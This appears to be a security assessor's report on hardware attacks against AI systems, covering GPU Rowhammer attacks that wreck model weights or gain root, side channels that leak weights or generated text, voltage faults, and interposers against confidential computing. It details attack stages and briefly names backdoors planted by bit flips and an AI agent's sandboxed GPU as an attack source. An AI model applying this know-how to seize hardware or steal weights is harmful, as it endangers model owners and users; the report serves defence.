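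All DRAM cells leak charge, so the memory controller regularly refreshes every row to restore it. In GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs, this happens about every 32 milliseconds. To flip a bit, an attacker has to fit enough activations between two refreshes. On NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a popular workstation card, the most sensitive cells that the Toronto group found needed about 12,300 activations.

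Many chips have a further defence called target row refresh (TRR). The chip monitors for rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also activate many decoy rows to make it miss the one next to their target.

Error-correcting code (ECC) responds to bit flips only after they happen. On these GPUs, it adds one byte of check bits to every 16-byte word of data. It can repair one flipped bit in a word, and it can detect two but not repair them. When three bits in a word flip, ECC may treat them as a single error and flip a bit that was correct.

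### One flip in a model's weights

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. It found only eight flips in four of the several hundred banks (sections of memory) on an A6000, but one flip can be enough to ruin a model.

Models often store weights in a 16-bit format similar to scientific notation, in which five bits hold the exponent. In an ordinary small weight, the top bit of the exponent is 0. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655 and distorts every calculation that uses it.

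In tests on five image-recognition models that were originally 57–80% accurate, a single flip in that top bit reduced each model's accuracy to about 0.1% or less. Two of the four flips tested hit this bit, while the other two hit less significant bits and had almost no effect. The attacker doesn't need to know which weight to hit, because after eight attempts on randomly chosen weights, the models had lost more than 99% of their accuracy on average.

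In this test, the attacker and victim took turns on one GPU. The attacker first looked for weak cells in their own memory, then released the piece containing one. The allocation software reused released memory immediately, so it gave that piece to the victim.

An owner who tests the model's answers would soon notice such a large drop, and could repair the damage by reloading the weights. The attack is mainly a threat to systems whose output nobody checks or that must run without interruption. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier work that used bit flips to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An ordinary accuracy test could miss such a backdoor.

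### From one flip to control of the machine

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flips bits in page tables instead of weights. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. It also keeps tenants apart, because a program can't reach a location its table doesn't list. NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in the same memory as users' data, where Rowhammer can flip their bits.

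The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker finds a weak cell and gets the driver to store one of the attacker's own page tables there.
2. A flip changes an entry in that table, so one of the attacker's addresses now leads to a different location.
3. The attacker gets the driver to put another of their page tables at that location.
4. The attacker can now edit the second table like ordinary data and point its entries at any part of the GPU's memory.

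On an A6000 without ECC, finding a usable bit flip took about three hours on average, and the remaining stages of the attack took less than 20 seconds. The attacker could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory. Copying the full weights of a language model, about 16 gigabytes, took a minute and a half. Prompts in the KV cache should be just as readable, although the researchers didn't test this.

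Secrets that stay in memory only briefly are harder to catch. The researchers also tried to steal encryption keys that were in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds at a time, and recovered 44 out of 1,000.

They could also sabotage a model without changing its weights. Altering one instruction in NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations reduced the accuracy of the same five image models to about 0.1% and changed their running times by less than 7%. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would not detect this attack.

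The attacker can then move from the GPU to the rest of the computer. GPUs can read and write the computer's main memory without involving the CPU. An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits each device to the parts of main memory that the operating system has assigned to it. If the IOMMU is off, an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can reach all of main memory and give their own program root privileges. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gave the attacker root privileges this way.

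Even with the IOMMU on, the GPU can reach the areas of main memory where it exchanges messages with its driver. Lin and colleagues altered those messages. The driver used a length given in one of them without checking it and copied too much data, overwriting its own control data. This let the attacker change the operating system's memory and become root. The researchers assumed the attacker had already learned certain memory addresses through other side channels.

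This last step depends on a software weakness, so NVIDIA could block it by making the driver check what the GPU sends. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver lacked such checks. They confirmed that the attack worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, then reported it in November 2025. An assessor should check whether the installed driver is newer than those versions and whether NVIDIA has added the missing checks.

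### Why error correction stopped being enough

GPUHammer and GPUBreach both require ECC to be off. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that NVIDIA advised customers in July 2025 to turn ECC on for workstation and data centre GPUs from several generations. That was good advice while attacks produced only a few isolated flips.

In *GPUThor*, a paper for the CCS security conference, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to produce many more bit flips. Earlier attacks activated the decoy rows about as often as the row next to the target. GPUThor activates that row much more often. This is difficult on a GPU because its memory system merges repeated requests for the same row, but the researchers found a kind of request that it doesn't merge. They also found that TRR acts much less often than earlier work had assumed, which let them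 use a longer pattern that activates the row next to the target many times, mixed with decoys, and then ends with decoys alone. Together, these changes gave 6.6 times as many activations of that row as GPUHammer.

| Attack | GPU | Flips per bank | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
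| GPUThor | A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |

All these counts were measured with ECC off. The headline claim of up to 23,500 times more flips comes from comparing GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on a different card. When both attacks ran on the same card, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000.

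A rough calculation shows why this matters so much for ECC. Suppose that n flips land independently and at random among m words. The flips form about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in m chance of landing in the same word. The expected number of words with two flips is therefore about

n² / 2m

Ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double flips. In four A5000 banks, GPUThor caused about 94,400 flips among 16.8 million words, which gives an estimate of 265 double flips; Lin and colleagues counted 306. The counts in the table come from their paper, but the estimates do not.

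| Four banks of | Flips | Estimated double flips | Double flips counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5000 | 94,389 | 265 | 306 |
| A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 |
| A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 |

The four counts add up to 387. They are all somewhat above the estimates, perhaps because flips cluster in weaker banks and rows. For GPUHammer's original eight flips in four A6000 banks, the same formula gives about one in a million, which is why ECC seemed sufficient in 2025.

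The researchers also found two triple flips, both on the A5000. The corresponding formula for triples, n³/6m², gives 0.5.

The researchers could turn on ECC only on the A6000, because the other cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't allow it. Hammering four banks of the A6000 with ECC on caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, or about one an hour. Each one stops every program until someone resets the GPU. If recovery takes about 20 minutes, as it can in a cloud, the machine is unavailable for roughly five and a half hours a day. The researchers estimate that an A5000 would have such an error every 20 minutes.

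An attacker can also use these errors to take over the machine. After detecting an error, the GPU lets running programs continue for about 10 milliseconds. If the error is in a page table, the attacker has enough time to become root on a machine whose IOMMU is off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in positions suitable for this attack.

With both defences on, the attack needs an error that ECC doesn't detect correctly. The researchers found one on the A6000, a triple flip that ECC treated as a single-bit error. ECC changed a fourth bit and let the program continue, so they could use the method from GPUBreach to become root.

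| ECC | IOMMU | Attack that became root on an A6000 | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | GDDRHammer, GeForge | One flip in a page table |
| Off | On | GPUBreach | One flip, and the driver's missing checks |
| On | Off | GPUThor | Two flips in one word, and finishing within 10 milliseconds |
| On | On | GPUThor | Three flips in one word, and the driver's missing checks |

The last row depends on a single triple flip on one card. For four A6000 banks, the formula predicts only 0.03 triple flips, so the researchers may have been lucky, or flips may cluster more than the formula assumes. Another A6000 might take much longer to break. An A5000 might take less time, because it produced more triple flips, but nobody has shown the attack on an A5000 with ECC on.

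Press accounts differ from the paper. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* and TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) both report one reset every two hours. The Next Web also says that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on, whereas the paper shows this only for the A6000.

### Which systems are exposed

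An attacker must run their own code on the GPU to hammer memory, which a customer who can only send prompts can't do. That code could come from another tenant, a malicious software package, or an AI agent whose sandbox includes a GPU, so a company that never shares its GPUs may still be exposed.

The type of card also matters:

| GPU | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | GPUThor flipped bits |
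| A10, L4, L40, laptop RTX 3080, workstation cards of the Ada generation | GDDR6 | No flips with GPUThor |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No flips with GPUThor |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips with GPUThor |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips with GPUHammer |

HBM is the stacked memory in many data centre GPUs. The negative results are encouraging but don't show that these cards are immune. The researchers hammered only one gigabyte of memory on each card where GPUThor failed, and they think a different pattern of activations might work. Cards of the same model can also contain memory from different manufacturers.

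The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but their paper doesn't list a GDDR7 card among those tested. GDDR7 and the newer kinds of HBM have additional error correction inside the memory chips. This makes attacks harder, although Rowhammer has defeated similar protection in computers' main memory.

The A100 matters most for large AI services. *GPUHammer* reports tests with a much weaker attack, and *GPUThor* doesn't list the A100 among the cards tested. Lin and colleagues point out that the A100 can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which would make it harder for one tenant to crash everyone else's work. But its ECC is also vulnerable to triple flips, so it won't prevent a takeover if someone finds a way to cause them on an A100. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

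The way tenants share a GPU changes what an attacker can reach. GPUBreach works when programs take turns on the GPU and when they run side by side under MPS. MIG partitions keep tenants' data in separate memory banks, which should stop one tenant from flipping another's bits directly, but nobody has tested GPUBreach on them. Giving each tenant a whole GPU also protects their GPU data from the others, but if the tenants run in containers on one host, a tenant who becomes root there can reach everyone else. Giving each tenant a separate virtual machine would probably confine the damage, because the attacked driver usually runs inside that tenant's own virtual machine.

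The researchers planned to publish GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, but it is unclear whether they did. An assessor should assume that a capable attacker could have a working version either way, because the paper explains the method and GPUBreach's code, which is already public, implements much of the rest of the attack.

### What to turn on, and what to watch

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, it recommends that operators turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how they share GPUs. NVIDIA also recommends its data centre products where security matters most. The Next Web reports that the researchers advise against sharing a physical GPU between tenants who don't trust each other.

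The weakness is in the memory chips, so a driver update alone won't fix it. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and better defences inside the memory, which would require new hardware. Updates could still limit the damage, for example by keeping page tables away from users' data so that tenants couldn't hammer the rows next to the page tables.

OSG reports that GPUThor has no CVE number, the identifier that many security tools use to look up known flaws, so a clean vulnerability scan doesn't show that a card is safe. The assessor has to check the card's model and settings directly.

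ECC is still worth turning on. GPUThor needed about a minute to take control of an A6000's memory with ECC off, but preparing the attack took four days with it on. ECC reduces usable memory by about 6% and slowed machine-learning tests on an A6000 by 3–10%, which may be why two cloud providers offered vulnerable cards with ECC off by default. Customers should ask whether ECC is on for the actual machine they are using, since NVIDIA's general recommendation doesn't show whether the provider has enabled it.

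ECC also helps reveal an attack. NVIDIA's status tool, nvidia-smi, shows how many errors the GPU has corrected, and a sudden rise may mean that someone is hammering the memory. Uncorrectable errors are easier to notice because they stop the GPU and make it replace the damaged row with a spare. After more than eight in one bank, the card reports that it qualifies for replacement under warranty. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours, so an operator whose card seems defective should check who was using it before returning it.

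An alarm for uncorrectable errors alone would miss the most careful version of the attack. During the four days of preparation, the researchers located the weak bits separately to avoid triggering an uncorrectable error. The final triple flip also counts as a corrected error. The operator therefore needs to check corrected errors often too, because the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops. With ECC off, GPUThor caused about 1,500 flips an hour on the A6000. If ECC corrected them at a similar rate, the counter could become unreliable within a few hours, and a weekly check might show a high number that was no longer rising.

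## What possession of the machine allows

An attacker who physically possesses the machine can disturb its supply voltage directly, whereas a tenant who wants to flip a bit has to hammer memory for minutes or days. The attacker with the machine also usually has easier options to try before tampering with the voltage.

| Grade | Equipment | Skill and time | Traces | What carries over to other units |
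|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using ports and storage | Cable, flash-memory reader | Basic electronics; hours to days | An opened case, perhaps a restart | Everything, if the units share a password or key |
| Probing a bus | Protocol analyser | Long preparation, then minutes per model | The machine must be off while the analyser goes in | Knowledge of the commands, for the same GPU and software |
| Measuring emissions | Probe, fast oscilloscope | Signal processing; days to weeks | Often a removed heat sink, but nothing in the logs | Where and when to measure |
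| Inducing faults | Pulse generator, soldering iron | Weeks to find the right moment, then minutes | Crashes, restarts, solder marks | The timing, after some adjustment |
| Opening the chip | Chemicals, microscope, ion beam | Specialist laboratory; weeks to months | A damaged or destroyed chip | The chip's layout |

The times are rough estimates, and the first attack on a new product takes much longer than the second. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* makes the same distinction between grades of attack that only measure the device, which are hard to detect, and those that interfere with it, which often leave traces.

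An attack method usually works on every unit with the same hardware and software, but a secret stolen from one unit is useful on others only if they share it. If a maker puts the same model in every camera, a thief can steal it by breaking into just one. But a thief who wants to know what a particular patient asked an AI medical assistant has to get access to that patient's device.

### Ports, storage and the link to the GPU

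If the storage isn't encrypted, the attacker can remove it and copy the model file using another computer. A debug port, which engineers use to inspect a processor while it runs, may give access to the model in memory. Banerjee and colleagues also list cold-boot attacks. Memory chips keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, and longer when they are cold, so an attacker can restart the machine with their own software and save what is left. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) cites a cold-boot attack that recovered weights, but not layer types, from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in AI accelerator.

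A better-protected machine may still expose the model while sending it to the graphics card over PCIe, the card's link to the main processor. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded the traffic on this link with a protocol analyser placed between the card and the motherboard. They assumed the seller had protected everything else with an encrypted disk, a TEE and secure boot, which lets only approved software start. These protections didn't help, because the weights crossed the link unencrypted.

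The researchers did most of the work before stealing a model. NVIDIA doesn't publish the format of its GPU commands, and only 1–2% of the recorded packets were useful, so they first ran models they knew and noted which GPU program each type of layer used. After that, they could copy a target model by recording it as it processed a single image. They rebuilt three image-recognition models on each of three graphics cards, which took 5–17 minutes per model. On 10,000 test images, the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals.

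The largest of these models had only 15 million parameters. The analyser could store 4 gigabytes of traffic in each direction, and a model of about 500 megabytes produced slightly more than that. If traffic remained roughly eight times the size of the model, recording a 16-gigabyte language model would take about 128 gigabytes of storage. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a larger analyser or making several partial recordings, so the limit hinders an attacker but is not a reliable defence.

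The attack dates from 2020 but remains relevant to workstations and on-premises servers, because the link is still unencrypted in ordinary deployments. It doesn't suit phones or small boards that have the processor and GPU on one chip. Some newer servers encrypt both the link and the memory, and attackers have responded by placing interposers on the memory itself.

### How emissions reveal a weight

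A processor's power use and radio emissions depend slightly on the numbers it handles. Changing a stored bit takes energy, so replacing 0000 with 1111 produces a stronger signal than replacing 0000 with 0001. The attacker can use this signal to test guesses about a weight, but can't read the weight directly from it.

Suppose a device multiplies a secret weight by inputs the attacker knows. For each possible weight, the attacker calculates the products, writes them in binary and counts the ones. The attacker uses these counts to predict the signal's strength, then correlates the predictions with the measured signal. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation near 0 means they are unrelated.

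In this invented example, the inputs are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the measured signals are 5.1, 5.0, 7.2 and 5.9.

| Guessed weight | Products | Ones in each product | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 9, 27, 45, 63 | 2, 4, 4, 6 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 11, 33, 55, 77 | 3, 2, 5, 4 | 0.94 |

The best guess is 3, but 11 is so close that the attacker would need more measurements to be sure.

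A real layer adds up many such products. The processor does this in steps, and the sum after step j is

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j · x_j

where w_j is the weight and x_j the input. Once the attacker knows the earlier weights, they can calculate the previous sum and guess only the next weight. They therefore never have to guess a whole layer at once.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method on NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computers for devices such as robots. They removed the heat sinks, placed a probe between capacitors near the processor and recorded the signal with a laboratory oscilloscope. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's structure and could use a second, identical device to learn when each weight affects the signal.

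On the older Jetson Nano, each weight had about 35,000 plausible values. The researchers needed up to 20 million recordings, which took ten days to collect, and recovered 9,564 parameters from two layers of an image-recognition model. On the Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters from one layer. Recovering each weight from the older board took about six minutes of computing, so a million weights would take one computer about 11 years. The work is easy to divide among many computers, and the researchers thought a rich company or a state could extract a whole model.

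NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. This doesn't help a company whose customers are the likely attackers.

### Why whole models are hard to extract

A GPU runs many calculations at once, so someone measuring the emissions of one also picks up noise from the others. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) turned some of this noise into signal by predicting the combined emissions of all the calculations that used the same weight, rather than those of a single calculation. On an Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network, typically with 100,000–300,000 recordings per weight instead of millions. They also attacked the Tensor Cores, the GPU's specialised matrix units, which most large models use.

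One attack isolated one weight at a time by using inputs that were mostly zero. That won't work against a language model, because the model first turns every token into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker can't choose freely.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, asked whether better measurements alone would make it possible to extract a whole model. They simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements and counted the recordings needed for a copy as accurate as the original:

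| Target | Layers | Noise-free recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Key of the AES cipher | – | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image model | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number of recordings needed seems to grow exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights has little effect. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are similar in size, but even 200,000 recordings and over $5,000 of computing weren't enough for ResNet-18.

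One reason is that a cipher scrambles its data more at every step, whereas an image model discards irrelevant information. Its deeper layers therefore receive less varied inputs, which makes candidate weights harder to tell apart. If an input is always zero, its weight never affects the signal.

Rounding also hides weights. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 8 is about 8.0078. If the running sum is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so both give the same signal.

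With noise estimated from the BarraCUDA measurements, the results were much worse. Qaiss and colleagues first used the same favourable conditions as that attack, with random weights and correct values for everything before the target. Using 12.24 million simulated recordings, they recovered 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's. On a trained model, where the attacker had to rely on their own earlier guesses, the figures fell to 33.9% and 1.74%.

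A thief doesn't need every weight to be exact, though. In the noise-free simulation, the imperfect copy of VGG-11 matched the original's accuracy of 92.78%. Recovering even a few layers reduced the data needed to train an imitation. Horvath and colleagues also point out in *Kraken* that an adapter is a much smaller target than a whole model. An assessor can reasonably treat stealing a large language model through emissions as impractical at present, but should be less confident about small networks and adapters.

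The attack is even harder from a distance. In another *Kraken* experiment, an antenna one metre away picked up signals, through glass, related to the weights of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a desktop RTX 4090 graphics card. The researchers assumed they already knew seven weights in each of three groups and tried to find the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one group, fifth in another and twelfth in the third, among 5,106 candidates. *Kraken* describes the attack as not yet practical.

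### Reading structure and text

Emissions reveal a model's structure much more readily than its weights. The TPUXtract attack targeted Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip for cameras and similar devices. The attacker runs possible versions of a layer on the chip, compares their emissions with the target's, keeps the best match and moves on to the next layer. Each layer has 5,530 possible configurations and takes about three hours to identify, so the 63 layers of one tested model would take about eight days.

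Kurian and colleagues recovered 99.91% of the settings across 18 models. A typical mistake was to give a layer 963 units instead of 965. They assumed the attacker had correctly guessed some connections between layers, and their attack doesn't recover weights. It also requires the attacker to run their own models on the device. A product that accepts only signed models would prevent this, but the attacker could try making the comparison recordings on a development board with the same chip.

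An attacker who wants the user's data may not need the weights. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an attack that recovers an Edge TPU's inputs from its emissions. The attack matters for devices that process faces or medical images.

Language models leak text in a similar way. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and held a probe against the underside of the board. They recorded the probe's signal while the model produced 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". A classifier trained on these recordings identified the word 97.2% of the time.

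To recognise other words, the researchers estimated the model's last hidden vector and used the public weights to turn it into a token, as Trail of Bits had done with leftover GPU memory. For words that hadn't appeared in training, the correct token was among the top 100 of 128,256 candidates 67% of the time. This can reveal the subject of a reply, but it is too imprecise to recover the exact words. The researchers also used the estimated vector to reconstruct the general meaning of prompts.

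The test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers fixed the processor's speed, used an electrical signal to mark the right moment in each recording, and always had the model produce the target word second. They also took the training and test recordings from the same collection, so the 97.2% figure doesn't show how well the attack would work on a different board. A real attacker would have to place a probe close to the victim's device while it was in use, but the attack would leave no trace in the device's software.

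### Faults and opened chips

Processors need a steady voltage, and a very brief drop can make one skip an instruction or read a wrong value. Attackers often time the drop for the moment during start-up when the device checks the signature on its software. If the drop disables the check, they can start their own software and have the device decrypt its own files.

In December 2023, at the Chaos Communication Congress, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob showed that a voltage fault could give them root on Tesla's Autopilot computer, which runs the car's driving-assistance models. They could copy its code and user data, and they extracted the key that identified that computer to Tesla's servers. Root access should also expose the models, without the attacker having to recover weights one at a time.

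Opening the processor is an attacker's last resort. Most large models are stored in separate memory chips, so the main reason to open the processor is to find the key that decrypts the model.

### Who holds the machine, and for how long

The owner of a camera or robot has unlimited time to attack it, and cheap ones are easy to buy in quantity. A car costs more, but its computer may be available from a scrapyard. The owner may also be a state that has agreed under a treaty to limit how it uses its chips. Such a state has the same access and a much larger budget.

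Phones are harder to probe because their chips are small and tightly packed. A thief with a locked phone has to get past its storage encryption, but the owner can unlock it. If an app stores its model as an ordinary file, the owner can probably extract the model without special equipment.

On-premises servers usually have separate graphics cards, so the Hermes attack is well suited to them. Their administrators may also be able to copy the model without touching the hardware. A locked rack protects the customer from visitors, but it doesn't protect a supplier's model from the customer, who has the key.

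An attacker has only a short time with a machine in transit, and it is normally off, so it has no emissions to measure and no decrypted model in memory. Encrypted storage therefore protects the model well. The larger worry is that someone adds a device or replaces a part before delivery. A repair technician may have the machine for days, switched on, and sometimes with the owner's password. An attacker who gets the machine after disposal has unlimited time and nobody watching, so the owner should erase the disks and destroy the decryption keys beforehand.

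### Devices that are offline

A cloud provider can stop giving keys to a compromised server. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, warns that a disconnected device can't rely on live monitoring, new policies or the revocation of keys and permissions. The device has to check its own state and enforce the rules locally.

Microsoft recommends treating the release of a key as a renewable lease. The device provides attestation, a signed statement from its hardware about the software it is running. If the software matches an approved version, the device gets access for a limited time and then has to attest again. With a seven-day lease, a stolen hospital scanner would lose access to its model within a week, but so would a scanner still in the hospital if the network failed for eight days. The length of the lease therefore depends on whether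 it would be worse for a thief to keep using the device or for the hospital to lose the use of it.

The lease has to run on a clock that the thief can't turn back, and the device must delete the key when the lease ends. Even then, an expired lease doesn't affect weights that someone has already copied. Attestation also can't detect a probe beside the chip, because the software hasn't changed. Microsoft recommends physical controls for what attestation can't detect.

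### What each defence buys

| Defence | What it buys | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | A stolen or discarded disk is useless without the key | The running device, which decrypts the model for itself |
| Secure boot | A thief can't simply start their own software | Bus probing, emissions, and faults during the check |
| Disabled debug ports | The cheapest way into a running device is gone | Attacks that don't need a port |
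| Tamper response | Opening the case erases the keys | Measurements from outside the case |
| Per-device keys | A key from one unit doesn't unlock the others | The model itself, if every unit has the same one |
| Valuable model kept on a server | The device's owner has only remote access to it | Imitation through queries; the device needs a connection |

The first three are cheap enough for most products and stop attackers who have few tools. Tamper response suits expensive equipment, since it needs power while the device is off and a false alarm can disable a working machine. Per-device keys stop a thief from using one unit's key to impersonate the rest, but they don't protect a model that every unit shares.

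Emissions need other defences. Metal shielding can block signals that travel across a room, but an owner can remove it. Changing the order of calculations or mixing random values into them makes the signals harder to interpret, but these methods usually need changes to the chip or its software tools (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, *No TPU Left Behind*, 2025).

They developed an alternative for Edge TPUs already on sale. The maker trains several versions of each layer and the device picks among them at random for each request, so the attacker's recordings no longer all come from the same weights. In the strongest configuration, a standard statistical test no longer detected leakage in most of the network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. Passing the test doesn't rule out a successful attack. Model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions, so the method is better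 suited to small models.

Keeping the valuable model on a server is the only one of these defences that removes the weights from the attacker's reach. A robot that must react immediately can't wait for a server, but it could run a small, replaceable model for urgent decisions and use the server for the rest. Using a server requires the user's data to leave the device, which may defeat the purpose of running the model locally.

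An assessor should test two units bought through normal sales channels, because engineering samples often have different settings. They can check whether each unit's debug ports are off and its storage is encrypted, and whether a key or password from one unit works on the other.

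## Whether confidential computing keeps out the machine's owner

Someone who owns a machine and has the password to it can usually access any model it runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as separating three roles: a cloud provider runs the chip, a company such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

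Confidential computing works fairly well against a machine's owner who attacks only through software, although researchers keep finding flaws that need patching. It works badly if the owner can open the server. In 2026, researchers broke the protection with a device made from $159 of parts.

### What the hardware promises

The processor encrypts everything the protected program writes to memory, using a key that the operating system and hypervisor never have. The hardware also blocks them from reading or debugging the program.

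Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way, and the protected machine is called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU.

A remote customer also needs to know that the protection is on and that the right software is inside the virtual machine, which is the purpose of attestation. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes and signs a hash of its software, a short number that changes if the software changes. This hash is called the measurement.

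A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to and what that program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that all parties be able to read the source code, build the program themselves and compare the results. Otherwise, whoever builds the program could add code that leaks the weights or prompts, and the attestation would still be valid.

### Loading a model, and who checks each signature

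Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented Intel server with an NVIDIA GPU. The steps below combine Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design with Intel's and NVIDIA's checking services.

1. The model owner encrypts the weights, uploads the encrypted file to ordinary cloud storage and keeps the decryption key in a key service.
2. The cloud provider starts the confidential virtual machine, and Intel's firmware records its measurement.
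3. The virtual machine obtains a signed report, called a quote, containing the measurement and a new public key. A key on the server signs the quote, and Intel's certificate vouches for that key.
4. The GPU signs its own report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), it derives its signing key from a secret built into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. A chain of five certificates links this key to NVIDIA.
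5. The virtual machine sends both reports to a verifier. In Intel's Trust Authority service, Intel checks the processor's report and passes the GPU's report to NVIDIA. Intel then issues a token with both results.
6. The key service checks the token and compares the measurement with those the model owner has approved. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
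7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU releases the keys for this link only after attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the hardware, and the model owner decides which software to accept, but nobody in this process signs a statement about where the server is or who can open it.

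Protection also depends on the GPU's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the NVLink connections between GPUs, so GPUs that share a model must send their traffic through the host to keep it secure. The newer B100 encrypts both. The H100's unencrypted memory is still difficult to tap, because it sits in the same package as the processor, where an interposer is hard to fit.

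### The model owner and the user need different things

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping the model secret and keeping the user's data secret as separate goals. A service can achieve one without the other, so a vendor that says its service "uses confidential computing" may be protecting only its own weights.

For example, a hospital might send patient notes to a model inside a TEE. If TLS ends at the provider's gateway, the provider can read the notes before they reach the TEE. To prevent this, the hospital's software has to check the attestation itself and encrypt the notes with a key that only the TEE can use. The hospital also needs to know that the program inside the TEE doesn't store or forward the notes.

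The model owner worries more about the key service. The cloud provider's service is convenient, but the provider can technically use it to decrypt the weights. Anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account can also decrypt them by changing the rule that controls who may do so. Running the key service on the model owner's machines avoids both problems, but the owner has to build it securely and connect it to the cloud. The third option is to run it inside the TEE, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. This is hard on systems where the TEE has no permanent storage.

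The list of approved measurements must also be kept current. Suppose version 4 of the serving program replaces version 3, which has a flaw. If version 3 stays on the list, an attacker can start it, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The key service should also refuse any virtual machine in debug mode, since the host can read that machine's memory.

An attacker who copies only the encrypted weights can keep them in case the key leaks later. For especially sensitive models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

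RAND's highest levels also call for TEEs that resist physical attacks. The TEEs in today's servers don't meet that requirement.

### What a cheap interposer can do

A server's memory modules sit in sockets outside the processor, so an attacker can place an interposer between the two. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that the traffic there is useful to an attacker despite the encryption meant to protect it. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

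Researchers built an interposer for DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, for under $1,000. They used second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

The attack works because encrypting the same data at the same memory location always gives the same result. An attacker can therefore see when a value repeats, even without being able to decrypt it. Earlier SGX processors for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the design to protect up to a terabyte.

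An attacker can recover a signing key just by noticing when encrypted values repeat. To produce a signature, the processor does a long calculation with a secret number. To save time, the software first stores a table of intermediate results, then works through the secret number a few bits at a time, using the table entry that matches those bits. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as the software fills the table, and recognises it when the software uses that entry later. With a table of 32 entries, for example, each recognised entry would reveal five bits, so 52 of them would reveal a 256-bit number. The attacker can then calculate the signing key. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

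The interposer could monitor only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so the researchers changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel and to make the processor fetch it from memory instead of its cache. These changes require administrator rights, which the machine's owner has but a visitor may not.

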